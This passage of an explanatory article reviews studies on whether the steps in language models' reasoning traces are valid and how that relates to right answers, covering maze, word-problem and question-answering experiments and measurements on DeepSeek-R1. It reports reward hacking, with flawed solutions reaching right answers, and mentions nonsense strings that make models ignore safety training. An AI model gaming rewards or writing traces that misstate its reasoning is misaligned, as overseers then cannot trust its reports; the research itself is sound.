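Models trained on swapped traces did better than models trained on correct ones in nine of the ten comparisons. They also did much better than models trained without traces. In one set of runs with 50,000 loop-free training mazes, a model trained only on paths solved 4.0% of familiar mazes, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on correct traces and 51.6% for one trained on swapped traces.

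As the researchers swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness in the traces.

The experiment shows that a trace can improve accuracy even when it is unrelated to the problem. The models trained on correct traces may still have used theirs, because they are separate networks and may have learned to solve mazes in a different way.

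The effect also seems to depend on the model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences.

| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free (Wilson) | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Loop-free (depth-first) | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
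| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Swapped traces added almost nothing for Qwen3. Fine-tuning on paths alone did as well or better on every maze type except random walls, where swapped traces led by half a point. Correct traces helped on two of the four types. Valmeekam and colleagues still regard these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, because swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes far above the 1.3% that the model achieved before fine-tuning. They note that Qwen3 may already have learned to solve mazes and only needed to learn the answer format.

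### Reinforcement learning on the maze models

The researchers trained the maze models further with the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, again with 16 attempts per problem. The table shows results on the type of maze each model had trained on.

| | Loop-free, before | Loop-free, after | Random-wall, before | Random-wall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right paths | 79.9% | 89.6% | 56.2% | 89.1% |
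| Valid traces among right paths | 97.1% | 98.2% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Right path and valid trace, among all mazes | 77.6% | 88.0% | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| Right path but invalid trace, among all mazes | 2.3% | 1.6% | 10.6% | 50.4% |

The first figure for the loop-free model's validity differs slightly from the 97.7% above because the paper gives both.

In the random-wall model, the share of right paths that had a valid trace nearly halved, mostly because right paths with invalid traces became more common. As the last two rows show, the share of mazes with an invalid trace and a right path rose by about 40 points, while the share with a valid trace and a right path fell by about 7.

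The same is true across all five types of maze. Before reinforcement learning, 10% of the random-wall model's invalid traces ended in a right path, and afterwards 53% did. The share for valid traces rose from 97% to 99%. Phi fell from 0.86 to 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.48 that the new totals allow. After training, a right path was poor evidence that the trace was valid, even though nearly all valid traces still ended in one.

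Closing a cell that wasn't on the open list was the first error in 40% of the random-wall model's traces, up from 18%, while malformed traces became less common. A model can make this error by skipping the line that creates a cell, as in the example above. If the model was mostly skipping such lines, its traces may have become less complete without becoming much less true. But a model that invents cells at random makes the same kind of error, so we can't tell from the error breakdown which happened.

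It's also unclear why the two models differed. Mazes with loops can have several right paths, so a flawed search may be more likely to find one.

Validity also rose in some models and fell in others when the researchers started from partly swapped training data. Among right paths on familiar mazes, it rose from 84.9% to 91.9% in a model trained with a quarter of the traces swapped, and fell from 30.3% to 13.2% in one trained with three quarters swapped. Both models found more right paths than before. These mixed results would be expected from a reward that ignores the steps, because training can then make traces more or less valid, depending on which traces happen to come with right answers.

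The size of the fall in the random-wall model is uncertain because validity varies a lot between training runs. A second random-wall model, trained from different random starting values but without reinforcement learning, has a listed validity of 58.9% on random-wall mazes, compared with 81.1% for the first. The 58.9% may be a share of all mazes rather than of right paths, since the listed validity is just below the share of right paths on every type of maze. If so, validity among right paths was about 91%.

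### Word problems with a known structure

The paper on word problems, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, appeared in September 2026 and uses iGSM, a program that generates artificial school mathematics. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All numbers wrap around at 23, so 21 + 18 is 16 instead of 39. The correct trace has five steps:

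> 1. Ilea per manatee: 18
> 2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
> 3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21
> 4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 16
> 5. Organs per marsh: 21 x 16 = 14

Because iGSM records which quantities each step needs, a checker can test more than the arithmetic. A trace passes only if every name is defined before it is used, every step uses exactly the right quantities, every sum is correct and the trace ends with the quantity in the question. If step 4 took its 21 from the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, the trace would fail, even though the total would be the same.

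The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. The table shows the results for 4,096 problems at each of three lengths.

| Operations | Valid, right | Valid, wrong | Invalid, right | Invalid, wrong | Right answers with an invalid trace | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,027 | 20 | 20 | 29 | 0.5% | 0.59 |
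| 20 | 3,154 | 132 | 256 | 554 | 7.5% | 0.69 |
| 23 | 1,626 | 109 | 750 | 1,611 | 31.6% | 0.62 |

The paper's main result, the rise from 0.5% to 31.6%, shows that a right answer is much weaker evidence of a valid trace on long problems than on familiar ones. But phi is about the same at 23 operations as at 15, so the rise doesn't mean that validity and correctness became less closely related.

The share rose because invalid traces went from 1% of all traces to 58%. The chance that an invalid trace ended in the right answer did not rise. It was 41% at 15 operations, where there were only 49 invalid traces, and 32% at both 20 and 23.

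Phi would be higher with a better checker, because this one confirms which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. In one problem about the bones of animals in a zoo, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. The trace passed because it used the right six quantities, but the answer was wrong. All 20 valid traces with wrong answers at 15 operations had this kind of error, as did 124 of the 132 at 20 operations.

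If those traces counted as invalid, phi would be 0.84 at 15 operations, 0.81 at 20, and at most 0.69 at 23. Phi would then fall as problems got longer, as the researchers say it does, but it would fall because fewer traces were valid. The chance that an invalid trace ends in the right answer would still be about 30% at every length.

### How the right answers survived

The checker shows what went wrong in each of the 750 invalid traces with right answers at 23 operations:

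| Problem with the trace | Traces |
|---|---|
| The trace does not parse, for instance because of an undefined symbol | 352 |
| A step used the wrong quantity, which had the same value as the right one | 234 |
| A step got a wrong value, which the model later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value reached the final calculation but cancelled out | 20 |
| Other | 25 |

In one of the 20 cancelling cases, the model got the wrong number of animals in a park. The number of zebra paddocks was 5 more than the number of animals, and the answer was 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 for any number of animals, so the answer was still right.

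Many of these errors don't change the final answer because iGSM uses only 23 possible values, so two quantities are often equal. Zeros are also common, and a zero in a chain of multiplications makes the product zero regardless of errors in the other factors. A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. Such coincidences are rarer in ordinary mathematics problems, so the 30% chance of a right answer after an invalid trace may not apply elsewhere.

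The models were also weaker than the original ones. In the results published with iGSM, the original model gave a right answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of problems with 23 operations, while the model here did so on 39.7%. Even if the original model had answered every other problem correctly, only 23.2% of its right answers would have had invalid traces. Training the model here for twice as long raised the share of right answers with a valid trace only from 68% to 71%.

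Errors of the second and third kinds are hard for a reader to spot. Just over half of the 750 traces had correct syntax and arithmetic, and the checker found their mistakes only by comparing them with the problem.

### Swapped and scrambled solutions

The researchers repeated the swapping experiment on iGSM. In a new experiment, they scrambled the beginning of each training trace, keeping the same names and numbers but in random order, and left the sentences after it intact. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer.

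| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The swapped model answered 81.7% of problems in the training range correctly, although every trace it wrote was about the wrong problem. But the model that wrote no trace did better, so the swapped traces did not help. Most problems in that range are short, and the swapped model correctly answered nearly all of those with up to four operations. On long problems, it did little better than always answering 0.

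This differs from the maze results, where swapped traces raised accuracy more than tenfold. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* suggests this is because the unfamiliar mazes have a different structure but the same size, while longer word problems need more calculations in sequence than a network can do in one pass. If so, the content of the trace matters most when a model has to store partial results in it, which fits the theoretical reason for writing steps.

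With 30% of the sentences scrambled, none of the traces passed the checker, but they still tripled accuracy at 15 operations compared with no trace. Validity was 0% partly because the checker fails a whole trace for one unreadable block, even if every sentence after it is correct. Step accuracy could therefore have been well above zero. The block also still contains the numbers the model needs, and the model may be able to use them even if a person can't.

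Models trained on iGSM usually calculate only the quantities that the question needs, as their training traces do. The creators of iGSM took this as a sign that the models work out in advance what is necessary. But when the researchers trained a model on traces that calculated everything, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems contained nothing unnecessary, compared with 99.9% for the usual model.

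They also asked the usual model about a different quantity in the same problem. For example, asking for the number of salivary glands in the manatee problem would make the last two steps unnecessary. Among the model's right answers to 20-operation problems, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the original question, so the model had partly learned to calculate whichever quantity comes last. This weakens the evidence for planning but doesn't rule planning out, because at least 90% of the traces still had no unnecessary steps.

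The researchers say that an invalid trace doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and that they did not measure faithfulness. They also consider it unwarranted to extrapolate directly from their small models to leading systems, and they don't dispute that monitoring traces can be useful even when the traces are imperfect.

### Two-step traces for question answering

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, a paper published at the ACL language-processing conference in July 2026, tested models that had already been trained on English text. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen with 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about short texts, with a two-step trace. The first step classifies the question, and the second picks out the relevant facts.

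In one question, the model must say where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The text lists ten facts about him. The correct trace gives the time relation as "during" and cites the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect training trace gives another relation and cites an irrelevant fact, but still ends with the right answer. After training on such traces, the small Llama model cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 and then answered "History Museum of Armenia".

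The table shows the share of right answers on three sets of questions: CoTemp (about overlapping dates), MARCO (from real web searches), and bAbI (simple deductions).

| Questions and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
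| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the seven rows, so correct traces don't reliably produce better answers. But having a trace helped a lot in only one row, MARCO with Qwen, and there correct traces did better. In the other rows, the models did about as well or better without a trace. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether steps have to be correct when a model depends on them.

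### The 28% figure

The abstract of *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* reports the paper's best-known result, that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. The project page restates this as a claim about correct traces alone, that they led to correct answers "only 28% of the time".

The paper's own results contradict the project page. Its error analysis gives the percentage of correct traces that were followed by wrong answers, and subtracting from 100% gives the percentage followed by right ones:

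| Questions | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | 48.2% | 57.2% |
| MARCO | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| bAbI | 94.5% | 95.5% |

None of these is close to 28%. The figure makes more sense as the share of all problems in one of the test sets that had both a correct trace and a right answer. That share would be low for any model that rarely wrote correct traces, even a perfectly reliable one.

The other percentages in the paper's text also need a denominator. According to the text, up to 94.76% of MARCO "samples" for Llama had a correct trace followed by a wrong answer. This must be a share of the correct traces, not of all test problems, because Llama answered 33.7% of all problems correctly. However, the figures for right answers with incorrect traces (25.7% on CoTemp, 32.7% on MARCO and 71.54% on bAbI) are shares of all test problems.

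The percentages match exact counts out of MARCO's 1,000 test questions and bAbI's 376. The counts are for models trained on correct traces.

| Questions and model | Correct trace, right | Correct trace, wrong | Incorrect trace, right | Incorrect trace, wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARCO, Llama | 10 | 181 | 327 | 482 | -0.29 |
| MARCO, Qwen | 25 | 338 | 238 | 399 | -0.33 |
| bAbI, Llama | 86 | 5 | 269 | 16 | 0.00 |
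| bAbI, Qwen | 85 | 4 | 270 | 17 | 0.03 |

Answers were about as likely to be right whether or not the trace was correct on bAbI, but much less likely to be right when the trace was correct on MARCO. Finding the right passage is unlikely to harm the answer, so this negative correlation probably has another cause. MARCO mixes questions about people, places and numbers with requests for descriptions. If descriptions are easy to classify and find but hard to match word for word with a reference answer, pooling the question types would produce a negative correlation.

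Similar counts aren't available for CoTemp, but right answers were somewhat more common there after correct traces (48.2% and 57.2%) than overall (39.6% and 52.9%), which suggests a weak positive relationship.

The paper's claim that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent is based on two non-significant chi-squared tests, one per model, with values of 0.34 and 2.93. Non-significant results don't prove independence, and 2.93 is not far below the significance threshold of 3.84. The tests also cover only the models trained on incorrect traces, which had learned to put a wrong trace before a right answer. For the models trained on correct traces, the MARCO counts above give values of about 86 and 111, which are far too large for trace and answer accuracy to be independent.

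There are reasons to doubt the trace grades. On CoTemp, the models trained to cite irrelevant facts still scored 57% and 74% for picking out the right ones. On MARCO, they scored higher on this step than the models trained on correct traces. A strict check of the cited facts would be unlikely to give that result. The classification step may also be too strict a test of reasoning. After training on correct traces, Qwen labelled the Hasratyan question "equal" instead of "during" but cited the right fact. The wrong label makes the trace incorrect, although the fact alone is enough to answer the question.

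### How people rated DeepSeek-R1's traces

The same study is one source of the claim that DeepSeek-R1's traces are hard to follow. The researchers collected R1's traces for CoTemp questions it answered correctly, and had GPT-4o-mini write a summary and an explanation of each. They then hired four groups of 25 people. Each group saw five questions with one type of trace, so only 25 people rated R1's own traces.

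Participants rated how well they could understand, predict and follow the reasoning, and how much work it took. The table gives averages over six questions about interpretability and three about workload, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Type of trace | Interpretability (higher is better) | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| R1's trace | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Summary of R1's trace | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Explanation of R1's trace | 4.3 | 2.5 |
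| Two-step correct trace | 4.8 | 2.5 |

One example shows why the difference in workload is large. R1 goes through every job in a French politician's career, concludes that two qualify, and picks one because the question uses the singular "position". The two-step trace only names the time relation and cites one fact. R1's traces still scored slightly above the middle of the scale for interpretability, so readers found them more tiring than incomprehensible.

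These ratings measure legibility. Two of the questions are labeled "faithfulness", but they cover whether the reasoning has gaps and whether it agrees with the text. Readers can't tell from the answers whether the reasoning reflects the model's computation. The researchers didn't grade R1's steps, so the study gives no step accuracy for R1.

Fine-tuning other models on R1's traces gave the most accurate answers for all but one model, and fine-tuning them on the two-step traces gave the least accurate. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* concludes that the best traces for training a model and the best explanations for a reader may have to be different. The results support that for this task, but R1's traces may train better models because they include more of the work. They are much longer and contain comparisons of dates that the two-step traces leave out.

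### Should anyone read traces as thinking?

Kambhampati and colleagues use results like these to argue that researchers should stop describing traces as reasoning or thinking. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that they presented this argument in a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. One example they criticize is DeepSeek's account of an "aha moment", in which the word "aha" in a trace seemed to mark a sudden insight. They think such phrases may appear because similar text was in the training data, without any matching event in the network.

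Valmeekam and colleagues, who published the final version of the maze study in 2026, offer another way to think about traces. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $PA$ that makes the model more likely to solve it:

$$P(\text{solution} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{solution} \mid T)$$

Training then teaches the model to write such text for itself. The text doesn't have to make sense to a person in this account, just as some strings of nonsense characters can make a model ignore its safety training. The researchers present this account as speculation. It would explain why swapped traces help in mazes, but it doesn't predict that they would not help on long word problems.

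The researchers also found that trace length depended more on how unfamiliar a problem was than on how difficult it was, though people often read it as a sign of how hard a model is thinking. For the loop-free model, the rank correlation between trace length and the number of steps A* needed was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. When they gave the model 100 trivial problems with no maze between the start and the goal, it solved only 5 and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

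The maze paper's advice is to check a system's answers with an outside tool instead of relying on its traces for safety. The experiments support part of this. They show that a right answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace, even when a model has learned only from valid traces and has no reason to hide anything. They also show that the link between right answers and valid traces can weaken on harder problems or with further training. Checking traces only on familiar problems would not have warned a developer of this.

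The support is much weaker for the broader claim that valid steps are poor evidence of a right answer. In the maze and word-problem experiments, models trained on correct traces were right at least 93% of the time when their traces were valid. Only the question-answering experiment showed little or no positive relationship between valid traces and right answers, and most of the models in it didn't need a trace to do the tasks. The three studies are also not fully independent, since they share a senior author and several methods.

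Small models are good for showing what can happen. Nobody can say exactly what text DeepSeek-R1 learned from, but the maze researchers knew every line of their training data and could change it. That let them rule out the idea that a trace must be about the problem to be useful. The percentages in these experiments depend on details such as the wrap-around arithmetic, the rules of A* and the random starting values, so they may not hold for other models.

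Large models also differ in ways that could make their steps either more or less valid. A maze model with a vocabulary of 944 tokens learns what "close" means only from its training traces, so swapping the traces removes the word's only meaning. A large model has already been trained on a lot of text in which conclusions follow from premises. That may help keep its steps connected to the problem, but it could just as well make the model better at writing steps that look right when they are wrong. The Qwen3-8B maze results fit the first possibility better, since only correct traces gave that model a clear advantage, but they come from one model on one task.

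## What has been measured on DeepSeek-R1 and other full-scale models

The claim that DeepSeek-R1's steps correlate only weakly with its answers is hard to trace to a measurement. To support it, a study would have to grade the steps in R1's own traces and report how strongly the grades correlate with R1's answers. Nobody seems to have published such a correlation.

A likely source of the claim is *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. The paper found weak correlations in small Llama and Qwen models trained on purpose-built traces. It used R1's traces only to train other models and to ask people how readable the traces were. Someone skimming the paper could easily attribute the small models' results to R1.

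Other researchers have made related measurements on R1 and its distilled versions, smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. These studies either measure something other than step accuracy or don't compare it with the correctness of the answer in each trace.

### Sound solutions and right answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, came closest to measuring a correlation for R1. They had R1 and QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model trained with outcome rewards, attempt 204 competition problems, of which 146 had a final answer to check and the rest required proofs. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged whether every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Three of them reviewed each label in turn.

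On the 146 problems with a final answer, 80.1% of the answers were right, but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound. These percentages correspond to 117 right answers and 58 sound solutions. Every sound solution had a right answer.

| Source of the problems | Sound, right | Flawed, right | Flawed, wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 28 | 24 | 7 | 0.35 |
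| International Mathematical Olympiad | 0 | 13 | 18 | undefined |
| OpenMathReasoning (a training dataset) | 30 | 22 | 4 | 0.30 |
| All | 58 | 59 | 29 | 0.40 |

The phi of 0.40 is about half the 0.81 for the physics traces, and about half of the right answers here came with flawed reasoning. Part of the 0.40 comes from pooling, since it is higher than either of the values above it. The International Mathematical Olympiad problems were hard enough to produce more wrong answers and no sound solutions.

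However, Guo and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error, while the physics labellers did not. One of their categories is "solution by guess", in which a model tries a few cases, spots a pattern and states the result without proving it. Such a solution may contain no false statement. Guesses made up 34.1% of the flawed solutions. If the same share of the 59 flawed solutions with right answers were guesses, counting those 20 or so as sound would make phi about 0.53.

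The graders also probably marked R1's solutions, not its traces. The dataset stores the two separately, and the solutions average about five steps, with a maximum of 13. R1's traces are far longer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an average of 8,793 tokens on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. A solution may leave out a justification that R1 worked through in its trace, or it may present a guess from the trace as a derivation. The 0.40 therefore can't be taken as a correlation for R1's traces. It isn't a figure for R1 alone either, because the published results combine the two models.

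The graders had the reference solutions and the results of an automatic check of the final answer, so their verdicts may depend partly on the answer. This would usually raise phi.

The paper's text mistakenly gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions with flaws. In its results, 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning. By the counts above, 26 of the 56 solutions (46%) were flawed.

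Guo and colleagues also tested how well seven language models could identify the flawed solutions. QwQ-32B, which had written some of them, had the lowest F1 score, 52.9. Its score rose to 74.3 when it checked one step at a time against a list of error types. Labeling every solution as flawed would score 63.4 on the OpenMathReasoning problems, and five of the seven models scored lower when they judged each solution as a whole. Automating this study would have required a much better judge than most of those available at the time.

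### R1's score on THINK-Bench

The most direct measurement of R1's step accuracy is *THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025), which tested eleven reasoning models on 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the essential steps for each question, about ten on average, then split each model's reasoning into steps and compared them with the list.

R1 answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and 88.3% of its steps matched a reference step (precision). It covered a smaller share of the reference steps (recall).

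| Questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.3% | 80.8% |
| Simple | 95.5% | 88.8% |
| Difficult | 81.1% | 72.8% |
| Mathematics | 94.1% | 78.6% |
| Physics | 89.6% | 81.4% |
| Chemistry | 83.3% | 81.4% |

The near match between precision and answer accuracy doesn't show how strongly the two are correlated. If traces with right answers averaged 98% precision and traces with wrong answers averaged 12%, overall precision would be about 88% and the correlation would be very strong. If both groups averaged 88%, overall precision would be about the same, but the correlation would be zero. Li and colleagues report averages for each model, which fit either case.

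The averages suggest that R1 often reached right answers despite steps that the judge rejected. If a trace had only ten steps and each independently had an 88.3% chance of passing, 29% of traces would pass at every step, yet 88.8% of answers were right. Either the rejected steps cluster in a few traces, or many of them did not affect the answer. Some may not have been errors, because a correct step can fail to match anything if it follows a route that Claude hadn't listed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their lists can't cover every valid route.

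Across all eleven models, the correlation between precision and answer accuracy is 0.82, mostly because four weaker models, all distilled versions of R1, score low on both measures. The smallest has a precision of 59.6% and an accuracy of 62.9%. Among the other seven models, the correlation is only 0.21, but seven models are too few for that figure to mean much.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reference steps and judged the models, and it was also one of the eleven models tested, which may have biased the comparison in its favour. The paper reports the results for three of the distilled models under different names in different places, so their individual scores are unreliable.

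In THINK-Bench's tests, R1's traces averaged 3,795 tokens, and the right answer first appeared after 1,912 on average. Much of a typical trace therefore comes after R1 has reached the right answer. A wrong step in that part does no harm unless R1 then changes its answer, which is one reason to expect many harmless errors in long traces.

### What R1 does after its first answer

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, identified stages in R1's reasoning by reading its traces, then had GPT-4o label 400 more traces and checked its labels. R1 usually restates the goal, breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer. It then reconsiders that answer in one or more further cycles before settling on a final one. R1's line breaks don't consistently match the units of its reasoning, so a grader who splits the traces at line breaks, as many researchers do,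 will get some steps that are only part of a thought.

Many of the later cycles repeat earlier reasoning. In one easy problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and R1 has to find the total. It gets 3 almost at once, then checks several times whether "half that much" could refer to something else. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination and found that R1 did more of it on harder mathematics problems. THINK-Bench reported a more favourable result, with Claude as the judge accepting 90.9% of R1's reflections as either finding an error or adding new support for an earlier conclusion.

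Reconsidering can also introduce errors. In another problem, eight people sit at a round table, and three of them want to sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and gets 120 × 6 = 720, which is right. It then fixes one person's seat and gets 240, which is wrong. In later cycles it gets 240 again and then 480. Because R1 moves between right and wrong attempts, its step accuracy would depend heavily on the scoring rule.

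On mathematics problems, R1 was most accurate at a moderate trace length, which varied by problem, and less accurate when it reasoned for longer. Marjanović and colleagues also report mismatches between R1's trace and its final output, and conclude that models like R1 need more consistent and faithful reasoning strategies. Such a mismatch would weaken the link between steps and answers even if every step were correct.

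DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that R1 sometimes gets stuck in incorrect lines of reasoning during long traces. A majority vote among several attempts raised accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, so at least some of these mistakes differ between attempts.

### The first step and the final answer

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* reports a correlation of 0.60 between the correctness of the first step and the correctness of the final answer in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. This is a phi coefficient, since both variables are yes-or-no.

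The researchers collected 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems. They defined a step as everything up to the next "Alternatively", a word that R1-style models often write when they change approach. They counted the first step as correct if the model gave the right answer from that step alone. They excluded problems that the model always or never got right, which left 38.

The 0.60 is therefore a correlation between an early answer and a later one. A first step full of false statements would count as correct if the model gave the right answer after it, and a flawless but unfinished step could count as incorrect. Of the grading criteria, this measures utility, not validity. The figure pools easier and harder problems, which probably raises it.

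A second experiment tested the effect of an error directly. The researchers took the model's correct solutions, deleted the sentences that revealed the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. In some copies, they also replaced any remaining mention of the right answer with a number that was off by 1 or 10. They then added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

| Model | Right answers after the correct step | Right answers after the altered step |
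|---|---|---|
| R1's 7-billion-parameter distilled version | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The alteration left almost all of the reasoning intact, so a model could have found the mistake by rechecking it, but mostly it did not. This is good evidence that an early error can cause a wrong answer in small reasoning models, and evidence against the idea that they ignore what they have written. But a solution with the wrong number near its end is an unusual error, because it practically gives the model a wrong answer to copy. A separate benchmark tested eight open reasoning models on flawed first steps, and their performance dropped by at most 11.4%.

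The researchers also used the first step to save computing power. A process reward model scored the first 512 tokens of 64 attempts, and the models finished only the highest-scoring ones. Majority votes among these were as accurate as votes among all 64, and the method used up to 70% less computing power. Step scores therefore help to predict right answers here, which may be partly because reward models learn to predict success as well as to recognize correct steps.

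### Abandoned attempts in R1's traces

Feng and colleagues found that ten models, including R1, were more often right when they abandoned a smaller share of their steps. In mathematics, the relationship was clearest on harder problems. The position of the first abandoned attempt in the trace made little or no difference.

To test whether the abandoned attempts caused the wrong answers, the researchers took 80 of R1's traces with wrong answers, cut each one off right after an abandoned attempt, and had R1 continue from there eight times. They compared the results with those from continuing just before the attempt and from replacing the attempt with a short summary.

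| Abandoned attempt | Left in | Removed | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in the trace | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| Last in the trace | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |

Removing the last abandoned attempt more than doubled R1's chance of reaching the right answer, which fits the view that abandoned attempts keep influencing the model.

Restarting from an earlier point could also explain part of the difference, because all 80 traces had gone wrong somewhere and a restart gives the model a chance to avoid whatever went wrong next. Summaries of what R1 had tried, without the details, helped it almost as much as removal, so the harm seems to come from the text of the attempt and not from the information that it failed. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, however, summarizing the first abandoned attempt barely helped.

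The measure also helps choose among answers. When Feng and colleagues generated 64 traces per problem and picked the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 5 to 13 percentage points higher than with a random pick, depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the abandoned steps without seeing the right answers, which rules out the most obvious way that an answer's correctness could have influenced the labels.

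These results are the best evidence from R1 itself that something in the trace is related to whether the answer is right, because they compare traces for the same question and include an intervention. They don't show a correlation between step accuracy and answer accuracy, since abandoned steps aren't necessarily wrong.

### Contradictions between traces

Xu and colleagues used contradictions between traces to predict which answers were wrong, without grading any steps. Their benchmark, R2PE, has about 38,300 questions and claims with five responses each. The responses come from six models older than R1, including versions of GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

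Their method combines the number of responses that agree with a consistency score, which they get from a model that estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. For each pair of responses, they find the sentence in one that has the least support in the other, then average the results over all pairs. Consistency runs from -1 to 1, and the combined score is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,(\text{votes} - 2.5)}{5} + \text{consistency}\right)$$

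On most tasks, the method predicts a wrong answer if the score is below 0. One example question is about the nationality of an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four responses give American and one gives Canadian, the correct answer. The votes contribute 0.6 to the score, so the method predicts an error only if consistency is below -0.6. Consistency is below that threshold here because the responses give conflicting information about who the actor is.

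The F1 score rose by 9.8 points on one set of factual questions but only 3.5 points on competition mathematics. Contradictions about names and places may be easier to detect than contradictions between two derivations. If so, the method would help less on the kind of problem R1 was mainly trained to solve.

### Whether outcome rewards make steps better or worse

R1's training rewarded right answers regardless of the steps, and researchers disagree about what that does to the steps. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, argues that the steps are better left unconstrained because training on human reasoning introduces human biases and keeps a model from finding better, non-human approaches. *Toward large reasoning models*, a survey, lists other reasons DeepSeek gave for not rewarding individual steps, including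 that steps are hard to define in general reasoning and hard to label accurately.

Guo and colleagues take the opposite view. They interpret the flawed solutions behind right answers as reward hacking, or getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. But they graded R1 and QwQ-32B only after training, so they can't tell from their data whether the solutions were less flawed before it.

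Uesato and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in 2022, with a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school problems. They tried training on final answers alone, on human solutions alone, and on combinations, including human solutions first and final answers afterwards. For half of the results, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right helped choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

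| Training | Wrong answers | Flawed traces among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final answers only, with reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, with reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers, with reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |

Adding final-answer training after training on human solutions made little difference to step accuracy. This sequence is closer to how DeepSeek trained R1, which first learned from a few thousand examples of reasoning, some written by R1-Zero and corrected by people. R1-Zero's training is closer to the first row. Both comparisons are loose, and the graders disagreed often enough that small differences in the last column mean little.

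Surprisingly, the reward model's scores for individual steps agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. Final answers therefore carried a good deal of information about steps, at least on these easy problems. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their dataset.

### An argument that outcome rewards favour correct steps

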